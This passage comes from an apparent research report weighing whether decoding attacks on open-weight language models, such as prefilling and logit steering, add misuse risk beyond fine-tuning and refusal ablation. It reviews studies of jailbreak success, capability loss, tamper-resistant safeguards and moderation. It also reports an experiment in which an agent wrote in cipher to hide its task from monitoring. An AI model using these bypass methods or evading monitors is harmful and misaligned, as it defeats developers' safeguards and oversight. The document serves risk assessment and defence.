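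The advantage also depends on the misuser having no other way to avoid the screening. People can avoid it entirely by fine-tuning on their own hardware or by downloading a model that somebody else has already modified. The advantage therefore applies only to people who need a model too large for their own hardware, cannot get a modified version of it, and have access to a host that offers the options the attack needs.

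### What providers can restrict

Hosts can reduce this exposure by restricting some features. Disabling prefilling, in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer, blocks the simplest attack but inconveniences developers who use it for formatting. Withholding token probabilities hinders ordinary logit steering, which needs the target model's probability for each candidate token. However, Wang, Li and their co-authors warn that this may not be enough if the service still allows prefilling and repeated sampling.

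Checking the answers is more general, because a harmful answer contains the same harmful text however it was produced. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free tool that does this and can return scores for harmful content alongside a model's response. A company can use the scores to block the answer, send it to a human reviewer or act against the customer's account.

Mistakes by output checks matter more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a host serves a million answers a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The classifier would produce about 1,090 flags a day, of which only 90 would be correct. Counting flags per account helps a great deal. If the errors are independent, a customer who obtains five harmful answers will almost certainly get at least two flags, while a harmless customer who makes 20 requests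 has about a one in 5,000 chance of getting that many.

A host that can check a model's answers may not do so. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined image tools on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people run models as web applications, and found evidence of output moderation on 3% of those it audited. Hosts of language models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that they monitor the models they run. Open weights also let a misuser move to a laxer host that runs the same model, so one company's restrictions protect only its own service.

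### Evidence from actual misuse

Documented misuse mostly involves methods less discreet than decoding attacks. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on models without safeguards, including ten that offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, including some that taught readers to build their own versions of commercial criminal chatbots. Jailbreak prompts and models without safeguards are the two main approaches in their summary of earlier research, which includes an investigation of 212 malicious services. They report no criminal use of a decoding attack, either in their own cases or in that summary.

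This is weaker evidence of absence than it sounds, because Lin and colleagues searched the forums for the names of models they had already classified as lacking safeguards. They could easily have missed discussions of decoding attacks on official releases. They also identified the models behind 65 web applications that advertised uncensored text. Thirteen used none of the models on their list and may have relied on jailbreak prompts, permissive commercial models or some change to decoding. Researchers would find even less evidence of an attack run on a private machine.

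The known cases suggest that many misusers feel little need to hide. Some services named their models on their own settings pages, and sellers advertised theirs on public forums. The risk of detection has evidently not made these people give up modified models.

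## Which route leaves the model more capable?

For most misusers, neither cost nor the risk of detection is much of a reason to choose a decoding attack over fine-tuning or a downloaded modified model, but better answers would be. Training and refusal ablation can damage what the model has learned, while a decoding attack can't because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, a decoding attack interferes with how the model writes its answer, which can spoil the answer even when the knowledge behind it is intact.

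### Why a successful attack can produce a useless answer

An attack usually counts as successful if the model gives a harmful answer instead of refusing, even if the answer is wrong. Capability loss, also called the jailbreak tax, is the drop in answer quality or accuracy that an attack causes.

A confident wrong answer can be worse than a refusal for someone misusing a model. They can recognize a refusal and try again, but they may mistake a wrong answer for a correct one. People who could spot the error often wouldn't have needed the model's help.

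Measuring capability loss on real harmful requests is difficult. Checking a weapon design takes an expert, and researchers rarely have a version of the model without refusals to show how good the answer could have been. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions:

1. They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and recorded how many the original model answered correctly.
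2. They made the model refuse those questions.
3. They attacked the model and compared the accuracy of its answers with the original score.

If $U_0$ is the original accuracy and $U_A$ is the accuracy of the answers that attack $A$ obtains, then

$$\text{capability loss} = \frac{U_0 - U_A}{U_0}$$

Refusals don't count towards $U_A$, so an attack that rarely works can still have a capability loss of zero. A misuser cares about both success rate and capability loss, and an attack with a much lower success rate can be far more useful. Suppose a model originally answers 94% of questions correctly. An attack that gets answers to 99% of the questions but has a capability loss of 91% gives the misuser correct answers to about 8% of all the questions. An attack that gets answers to only half of the questions but loses no accuracy gives correct answers to 47%.

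### What *The Jailbreak Tax* found

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The questions included 1,000 on biosecurity and 1,000 grade-school maths problems. To get the models to refuse these subjects, the researchers used a system prompt in some tests and fine-tuning in others.

The largest loss of accuracy came from an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. Under this attack, Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 91% of its accuracy on grade-school maths. The model originally solved 94% of these problems, so at that maximum loss, fewer than one in ten of the answers the attack obtained were correct.

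Fine-tuning the model to answer again largely preserved its accuracy in both subjects, as did filling the prompt with many examples of compliance. This shows that the refusals had not destroyed the underlying ability, and that the losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and the capability loss it caused. Fine-tuning and the rewriting attack, for instance, had similar success rates on the biosecurity questions but very different losses.

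An artificial refusal to do maths might behave differently from a real refusal to help with weapons. To check this, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to be about subjects such as drug trafficking, so that the existing safety training of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku made it refuse most of them. They also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and used only the problems that the model could solve in that form. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In one example, a model under attack worked through a smuggler's pay rises in detail and gave a difference of 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

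The fine-tuning result is encouraging for an attacker, but the test favoured fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues retrained the model on questions and correct answers from the same subject, which may have refreshed its skill as well as removing its refusals. Fine-tuning on careless or inaccurate examples could produce a worse model. The study shows that fine-tuning can preserve capability, but none of the eight attacks was a decoding attack, so it doesn't show whether decoding attacks preserve capability too.

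### Do more capable models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found that the losses were about as large on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B and 70B versions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite for closed models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 attacks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might.

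On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% of its accuracy under the attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Even under attack, it scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when not attacked. Someone who wants to misuse a model might therefore do better by attacking a strong model than by using a weaker one that hasn't been attacked.

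The two studies disagree partly because they used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 attacks on Claude hid the request in a code or cipher, and a model that can't read the request can't answer it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Several attacks without a cipher reduced performance by less than 10% on every model from Claude Sonnet 4 upwards. Much of the improvement in more capable models therefore came from their being better at reading ciphers. That skill doesn't help under a decoding attack, because the request stays in plain language.

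The difference between recall and reasoning matters more for decoding attacks. Averaged over the models, the attacks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on a biology test that depends mostly on recall, and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need much more reasoning. Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss came from a test of planning molecular cloning, where its score fell from 97% to 73%. On the other four tests it lost about five percentage points or less. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive, because they had only five tests and these differed in other ways.

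They also found that attacks that added more text to the prompt caused greater losses in capability. This suggests that decoding attacks should reduce capability fairly little, since prefilling usually adds little text and logit steering adds none. But FAR.AI's study of prefilling found that even a few words can greatly reduce capability if they stop a model from reasoning.

### FAR.AI's prefilling study

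Struppek and colleagues tested prefilling on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test set was 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote 23 kinds of opening, none adapted to a particular model, and made five versions of each for every request, so an attacker could try 115 openings per request.

Two AI judges scored the answers without seeing the openings. An answer counted as a success only if both judges rated it harmful and the one that graded helpfulness gave it at least 0.8 out of 1. Struppek and colleagues also gave the models each request 115 times with no opening, to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts. Repeating the requests was enough to get harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1 for 83% of them, so prefilling could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points. Most of the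 other large recent models refused more reliably.

When an attacker could use any of the generic openings, prefilling succeeded on close to 100% of the requests for five of the six large recent models that the study highlights, and on 75% for the sixth, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. With only the best kind of opening for each model, an attacker would have succeeded 74% of the time on Z.ai's GLM-4.7, one of those five, and more than 90% of the time on each of the other four. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

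A successful answer is harder to define for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the final answer. Several gave the harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the content was usually well organised and anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning.

A published model with its refusals ablated wrote most of the openings. Attackers therefore don't have to write them by hand, but this also weakens the case that prefilling adds risk, because an attacker who copies the method still needs a modified model. That model can be much smaller than the target.

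### How much capability prefilling costs

To measure capability loss, Struppek and colleagues prefilled the start of three models' answers to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond and from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. They compared each model's scores with and without prefilling. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, they did not first train the models to refuse the questions, so the test measured only the damage from prefilling.

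Generic openings that left gpt-oss-120b's reasoning stage in place succeeded on only 25% of the harmful requests. Openings that skipped the reasoning succeeded on at least 99%, but almost all of them lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three kinds of opening that worked best across the large models lowered the score by 17 to 38 points. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell by an average of 14.8 points from 70.3%.

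A single opening tailored to gpt-oss-120b did much better, succeeding on 92.2% of the harmful requests while lowering the model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. Struppek and colleagues say that it took little effort to write, although they first had to study how the model responds to borderline requests. A careful attacker can therefore avoid most of the large drop in reasoning ability that a generic method may cause.

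The two Qwen3-Next models, one built for reasoning and one for direct answers, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most openings. A few openings improved their scores slightly. The larger losses came mainly from openings that garbled the text, and those openings rarely succeeded on harmful requests.

### Prefilled answers compared with ablated models

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with tampering. They took a published ablated copy of each of the three models and gave it the same 179 requests, five times each, without prefilling. For each request, they selected the most helpful answer from the prefilled model and the most helpful from the ablated copy, giving priority to longer answers. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, then chose the better of the two for clarity, completeness and depth. It judged every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

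| Model | Success, all generic openings | Success, ablated copy | Answer the judge preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | At least 99% | 98.3% | Prefilled, in 86.9% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next, direct answers | Close to 100% | 91.6% | Ablated, in 85.8% of cases |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 75% | 78.2% | Ablated, in 92.2% of cases |

The two routes succeeded about equally often, but the quality of their answers differed sharply, and which route gave better answers depended on the model. On the Qwen3-Next reasoning model, tailored openings raised the share of cases in which the judge preferred the prefilled answer from about 8% to 28.5%.

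These preferences are the reverse of what the maths results would suggest. Prefilling badly damaged gpt-oss-120b's maths and left the Qwen3-Next models' almost untouched, yet the judge preferred the prefilled answers from gpt-oss-120b and the ablated copies of the Qwen3-Next models. Struppek and colleagues suggest this is partly because many harmful requests require facts more than reasoning, so a model that has stopped reasoning can still write a full answer. The judge may also have rewarded detail whether or not it was correct.

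The way the answers were selected probably helped prefilling, because its answers could come from up to 115 attempts per request, while the ablated copy had only five. This makes the two Qwen3-Next results more convincing, because the ablated copies won with fewer attempts, and the gpt-oss-120b result less convincing. The comparison also used only one ablated copy of each model. If the copy of gpt-oss-120b was a poor one, someone seeking to misuse the model could look for a better one.

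Struppek and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and all the scoring was automatic. They checked some of the automated judges' decisions on harmfulness and found a few errors in each direction, which did not appear to change the overall pattern. Most of the requests asked for general information, so the study provides little evidence about difficult technical problems that take many steps to solve.

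Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were factually correct. Struppek and colleagues expect that most were, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That inference is reasonable for Qwen3-Next, which kept its accuracy under prefilling, but much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose scores on harmless questions fell substantially when the prefilled openings skipped its reasoning.

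### What changing the weights costs

Ablation also damages any other abilities that rely on the refusal direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found signs of this in four reasoning models, which generally did worse on three hard reasoning tests after ablation.

The loss of capability varies with the method and the model. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared ablation tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Scores on grade-school maths changed the most, ranging from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. Two of the tools lowered scores by less than a third of a point on average.

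Newer results mostly show smaller losses. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 ablated models from ten originals, most with 22 to 32 billion parameters. Their average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. A few experimental edits outside this group did far more harm, and one lowered the scores of Google's Gemma 4 31B by an average of 21 points.

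The 42 models lost little capability, but they still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average. Eight ablated models published by others refused only 6.4%. For two of the newer original models, Young found that published copies refused far less than his own versions, with only small changes in capability. A misuser who picks a good copy can therefore avoid most of the capability loss, as a careful attacker can with prefilling.

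Nikolić and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also preserve most of a model's ability. The high harmfulness scores in TamperBench support this, because Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that kept at least 90% of the model's original accuracy on a general test.

### Does decoding preserve capability better?

The evidence doesn't support the claim that decoding attacks generally leave models more capable than fine-tuning or ablation does. Good fine-tuning, good ablation and tailored prefilling can each keep the loss of capability to a few percentage points, but careless versions of each can reduce it severely. The choice of model and the attacker's skill seem to matter more than whether the attack changes the weights.

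In principle, prefilling should preserve a model's capability, because it fixes only the opening words and the unaltered model writes the rest with all its knowledge available. The maths results for Qwen3-Next fit this explanation. But the results for gpt-oss-120b show that a model that normally works through a problem before answering can lose much of its ability if the opening makes it skip that work.

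Logit steering is harder to assess. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how harmful the steered answers were, but they did not test accuracy on questions with known answers. The steering formula shows how errors could arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model gives the correct next word in a technical answer a probability of 0.9 and a wrong word 0.1. The unaltered small model gives the correct word 0.6, but training away the other small model's refusals has also made it less reliable, and it gives the correct word only 0.4. At $\alpha = 1$, the steered probability of the correct word is

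$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4/0.6}{0.9 \times 0.4/0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.6/0.4} = 0.8$$

At $\alpha = 1.5$ it falls to about 0.73. The large model on its own still favors the right word, but the weaker model's influence makes a wrong word more likely. An attacker could limit the damage by steering only the first part of the answer, where most refusals occur.

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. *Willing but Unable* (2026) tested whether coding models could insert security flaws into programs on request after ablation had removed their refusals. A model with 3 billion parameters had rarely refused before ablation, so ablation changed little, and it still did worse than larger ablated models. Ablation made the larger models willing, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. Prefilling can't add capability either, so an attacker who needs more than the original model can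 do has a reason to fine-tune it, even if decoding attacks preserve its capability perfectly.

### Long agentic tasks

Most of these tests required a single answer. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and choosing each step based on earlier results. Small losses in reliability can add up over such a task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. If an attack lowers its reliability to 98% per step, it completes the task about 36% of the time.

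Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this kind. They gave a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without refusals 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine attacks. Its scores fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the single-turn questions. But under five of the attacks, they told the agent to keep writing in cipher to hide the task from a company's monitoring. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately has no monitor to evade, so the 40% figure probably overstates the loss they would see. Attacks that interfere throughout a task may still greatly reduce capability, since most of the attacks without a cipher also caused large losses.

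A one-time change to the weights may suit long agent tasks better than a decoding attack. An agent starts a new response after every tool result, and the model can refuse each time. Prefilling may have to overcome these refusals repeatedly without breaking the format that the tools expect. Logit steering would need its small helper models to handle the whole task, including tool results that they may not be able to process correctly. A modified model runs in ordinary agent software with no further intervention.

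This advantage is plausible but untested, and refusals at later steps may be less of a problem than they appear. Once an agent has complied for a while, its own earlier work may make it more likely to continue, and the attacker can retry any step it refuses. Undetected errors are harder to fix than refusals.

A change to the weights also affects every later decision, and not always in the way the attacker wants. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared the bets that models placed before and after ablation. The ablated Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Ablation also made the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. An attacker who ablates a model once may not have to intervene at every step, but the resulting agent's judgement will differ somewhat from the original model's.

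## What if a model resists fine-tuning but not decoding, or the reverse?

The sceptical argument assumes that fine-tuning is cheap and effective. That is true of most open-weight models today, but several research groups are developing tamper-resistant safeguards, which are training methods that aim to preserve a model's refusals after someone tampers with it. If one of these methods worked, decoding attacks could add more risk than they do now, even if the attacks themselves did not improve.

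Under the earlier formula, a route adds risk only if it is worth more to a misuser than the best alternative. If a decoding attack is worth 0.7 and fine-tuning is worth 0.85 (both numbers are invented), the decoding attack adds nothing. If a safeguard cuts the value of fine-tuning to 0.2, the same attack adds 0.5, provided the misuser has no other option worth more than 0.2.

This is mostly hypothetical so far, because TamperBench found that published defences largely fail against full-strength fine-tuning. But researchers have also tried prefilling and refusal ablation on TAR and SEAM, two of the best-known defences.

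### TAR: simulating attacks during training

Ordinary refusal training makes a model refuse as released. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, tries to make it refuse even after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a training cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
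2. The training software fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, as an attacker would. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps.
3. The software measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
4. It calculates what change would make the attacked copy safer, and applies that change to the original weights.
5. It also adjusts the original to preserve its performance on harmless text, then starts again with another simulated attack.

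If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, TAR looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{safety}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is small when the attacked copies remain safe on average, and the second is small when the original model remains useful. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. Step 4 is an approximation because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computation.

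The measure of safety used in step 3 greatly affects how well the model resists attack. Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as high as possible. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead rewarded it for keeping the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible, it eventually learned to resist for the whole simulated attack.

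TAR worked best at suppressing knowledge. An unprotected Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and the average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks was 35.2%. With an earlier method called RMU, the attacks raised the score from 31.2% to 64.9%.

The gains for refusals were much smaller. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. In the knowledge experiments, it lowered accuracy on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Its resistance to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, was uneven.

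Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR only against fine-tuning and explicitly left jailbreaks out of their threat model.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method meant to ensure that training a model on harmful examples also ruins it.

Fine-tuning works by following gradients. The gradient of a model's error shows which small change in the weights would increase the error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker takes a training step of size $\eta$ on harmful examples, the model's error on harmless tasks changes by approximately

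$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,(g_h \cdot g_b)$$

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful answers ($g_h$) and harmless tasks ($g_b$) point in opposing directions. The product $g_h \cdot g_b$ is then negative, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks. For example, if $g_h = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the product is −0.8, and a step of 0.1 raises the error on harmless tasks by about 0.08.

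A short attack might stop before doing the model much damage. SEAM therefore also pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to get them and damages the model more in the process. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps keep its general abilities stable.

In one test on Llama 2 7B, Wang, Zhu and Wang attacked the model with kinds of harmful material that were not in SEAM's training data.

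| Model and attack | Harmfulness score | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, before attack | 5.0% | 51.6% |
| Unprotected, strongest attack | 77.5% | 48.9% |
| SEAM, before attack | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| SEAM, weakest attack | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| SEAM, strongest attack | 0.0% | 26.6% |

A weak fine-tuning attack left most of the SEAM model's safety in place, while a strong one reduced its scores on some tests to near chance. Only gradient-based attacks trigger this self-destruction, so prefilling and refusal ablation avoid it.

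### Prefilling and ablation against the two safeguards

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied TAR and SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B and then attacked the protected models with prefilling and refusal ablation. Only prefilling is a decoding attack, because their version of ablation permanently edits the weights, although they describe both as inference-time attacks. The table gives success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

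| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
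| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Prefilling raised the success rate against the protected models by at most nine percentage points, and in one case lowered it by two. Ablation, a weight edit that needs no training, succeeded 73% to 96% of the time against SEAM and 26% to 62% against TAR. The large failures therefore came from ablation rather than decoding.

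Ablation got far more chances in this comparison, though. Kuo and colleagues used the same generic opening to prefill every response, but they tried 96 versions of the ablation edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. Against SEAM, a single version picked at random succeeded only 4% or 5% of the time, slightly less often than prefilling. Five versions chosen by first testing them on other requests succeeded 69% to 95% of the time, so ablation still beats prefilling when an attacker makes only a few tries.

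TAR's apparent resistance to ablation is less certain. The table gives ablation a 33% success rate on HarmBench, but Kuo and colleagues' analysis of smaller searches lists 77% for the full search on the same model and requests. In another of their experiments, which used a different judge, ablation succeeded 83% of the time on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the table.

TAR also damaged the model more than ablation did. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the original model scored 68.0%, the SEAM version 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%. Ablation changed each of these scores by less than two points.

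Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the protected models on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against SEAM and 50% against TAR, compared with 77% against the unprotected model. The SEAM result conflicts with a similar test by Wang, Zhu and Wang, in which the SEAM model had a harmfulness score of only 9.5% even when 20% of the examples were harmful. The two tests used different base models, judges and training data for the safeguard, any of which could explain the difference.

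These results include no model that resists fine-tuning but not decoding. If anything, the 8B models showed the opposite pattern, since fine-tuning and ablation often worked on them while a generic prefill mostly failed.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports broader failures. It covers three models, including SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its original training, and a 1B Llama with a self-destructive safeguard. Refusal ablation substantially increased harmful answers, and so did prefilling combined with a malicious system prompt. The result for this combined attack doesn't show how much prefilling contributed.

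### Would stronger prefills do better?

Stronger decoding attacks would probably succeed more often against TAR and SEAM. The opening that Kuo and colleagues used was nearly as ineffective against the unprotected 8B model, where it raised success by only four to seven points, so its poor results against TAR and SEAM may be due more to the opening than to the safeguards. Choosing from many openings worked far better in FAR.AI's prefilling study, and Kuo and colleagues also suggest that a better-chosen opening could succeed more often.

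Even the generic opening was more effective on some small models. Against a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling raised success from 1% to 34%, compared with 16% for ablation and 63% for the two together. On a 3B Llama with SEAM, adding a prefill to ablation raised success from 41% to 80%. In these cases, prefilling would add real risk for someone limited to ablation, although such small models can usually do less harm. Prefilling did not help against TAR on the 1B and 3B Llama models, where success rates fell slightly.

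*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a workshop version of the same study, concludes that current defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment. If that fully explained the results, forcing an agreeable opening should usually be enough to make a model comply. The results for SEAM on small models partly fit this explanation. The 8B results don't, though better openings might change that.

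Logit steering could be a more serious threat to a model that resists fine-tuning. The attacker trains only the small helper model, which may lack the target's protection. A developer that adds a strong safeguard to its next large model cannot add it to smaller models that people have already downloaded. If one of those smaller models shares the new model's vocabulary, an attacker could remove the smaller model's refusals and use it to steer the protected model.

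Kuo and colleagues did not test steering, and it might fail for two reasons. If the safeguard makes the large model almost certain to refuse, steering may be too weak to prevent the refusal. If the safeguard suppresses harmful text throughout the answer, the large model may add little to what the helper can already produce.

### Blocking decoding while fine-tuning stays open

Developers can also try to block decoding attacks first. Qi and colleagues' deeper refusal training stopped most prefilling attacks on Llama 2 7B. Rachidy and colleagues tested this training against a stronger attack, which forces an agreeable opening and then suppresses refusal words throughout the answer. They compared the training with their own defence, which replaces refusals with harmless answers.

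| Model | No added defence | Deeper refusals | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 59% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89% | Not tested | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | Not tested | 13% |

The harmless answers might work less well against logit steering, which also makes harmful words more likely. The test may also overstate how well the defence works, because the defence's training examples used 34 agreeable openings similar to the one the attack forced. The result depended heavily on the training method. With the same data but a more common method, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time on the 3B Llama.

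Rachidy and colleagues did not try to remove the defence by fine-tuning. They added it with LoRA on a single graphics processor, which took a little over three hours for the 3B model. An attacker with the weights could probably remove it with a similar amount of training.

Kuo and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a defence can weaken one attack without weakening another. Their defence simulates refusal ablation during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered ablation's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 77% of the time, the same as before. When they added the defence to a TAR model, ablation succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%, the lowest fine-tuning rate of any combination they tested.

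Blocking a route prevents only the harm that people could not have done by another route, so the benefit of blocking decoding attacks is their marginal risk. In the earlier example, forty people can carry out a decoding attack, and thirty-eight of them could also download a modified model. Suppose another twenty-two can fine-tune the model or download a modified copy but can't interfere with decoding.

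| What the developer blocks | People who can still misuse the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| Decoding only | 60 |
| Fine-tuning and modified copies only | 40 |
| Both | 0 |

Blocking only decoding stops two people, blocking only the other routes stops twenty-two, and blocking everything stops all sixty-two. The other thirty-eight can switch between decoding and another route, so they are stopped only when both are blocked. A defence against decoding can therefore stop very few people on its own and still be necessary once a developer has a working defence against fine-tuning.

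Even before then, such a defence protects hosted services that let customers prefill answers but not change the weights, and it may deter people in the days before anyone publishes a modified copy.

The two kinds of defence also face different standards. A tamper-resistant safeguard has to withstand the most capable attacker, since one successful team can publish a modified model for everyone else. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it onerous. Even so, a modified copy of GLM-5.3 appeared three days after the weights were released, and if a safeguard extended that delay to three months, decoding attacks would have much longer to add risk.

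### Removing the knowledge itself

Both kinds of defence leave harmful knowledge in the model and are meant to block access to it. If developers keep that knowledge out of the model altogether, a decoding attack cannot extract it.

Suppose a model never learned a ten-step procedure, and at each step it finds four continuations equally plausible, only one of which is right. Prefilling may get it to write all ten steps, but the chance that every step is right is

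$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

An attacker who generated a million answers would probably get a correct one, but could not recognise it without already knowing the procedure or testing the answers. Testing a million chemical procedures is impractical, but computer programs can be quick and cheap to test, so repeated sampling is more useful to an attacker in hacking than in chemistry or biology.

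Fine-tuning can supply missing knowledge, but retrieval is often easier because the attacker can put documents in the prompt or connect the model to a search engine. If the model still refuses to use this material, a decoding attack could help. Ablation or a modified copy of the model could also help, so retrieval doesn't by itself give decoding attacks an advantage.

The best evidence for removing knowledge comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data. According to Casper and colleagues, work of this kind has significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training but also discarded many harmless documents.

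Filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and others that found it ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering gives more lasting protection when it removes material on a whole scientific or engineering field than when it targets a niche topic or a general tendency, such as toxicity. SafeLM's failures under prefilling and ablation are consistent with this. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

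Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit these skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. A version trained without the restrictions solved 90.5% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

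The reduction was small partly because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the filtering could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security material from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

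Repeated sampling might also recover much of the difference. According to Maier, the scores count a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a score of 81% would imply a 42.5% chance of success per attempt, and five attempts would raise the score to about 94%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would probably be smaller, but an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works and keep trying.

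An attacker may not need to get past the model's refusals. TechInformed reports that British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. If K3.1 Pro is similar, neither decoding attacks nor fine-tuning would have many refusals to remove. Fine-tuning could restore some of the lost skill, but few people can train a model with almost three trillion parameters. It may be easier to switch to DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin.

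### The four combinations

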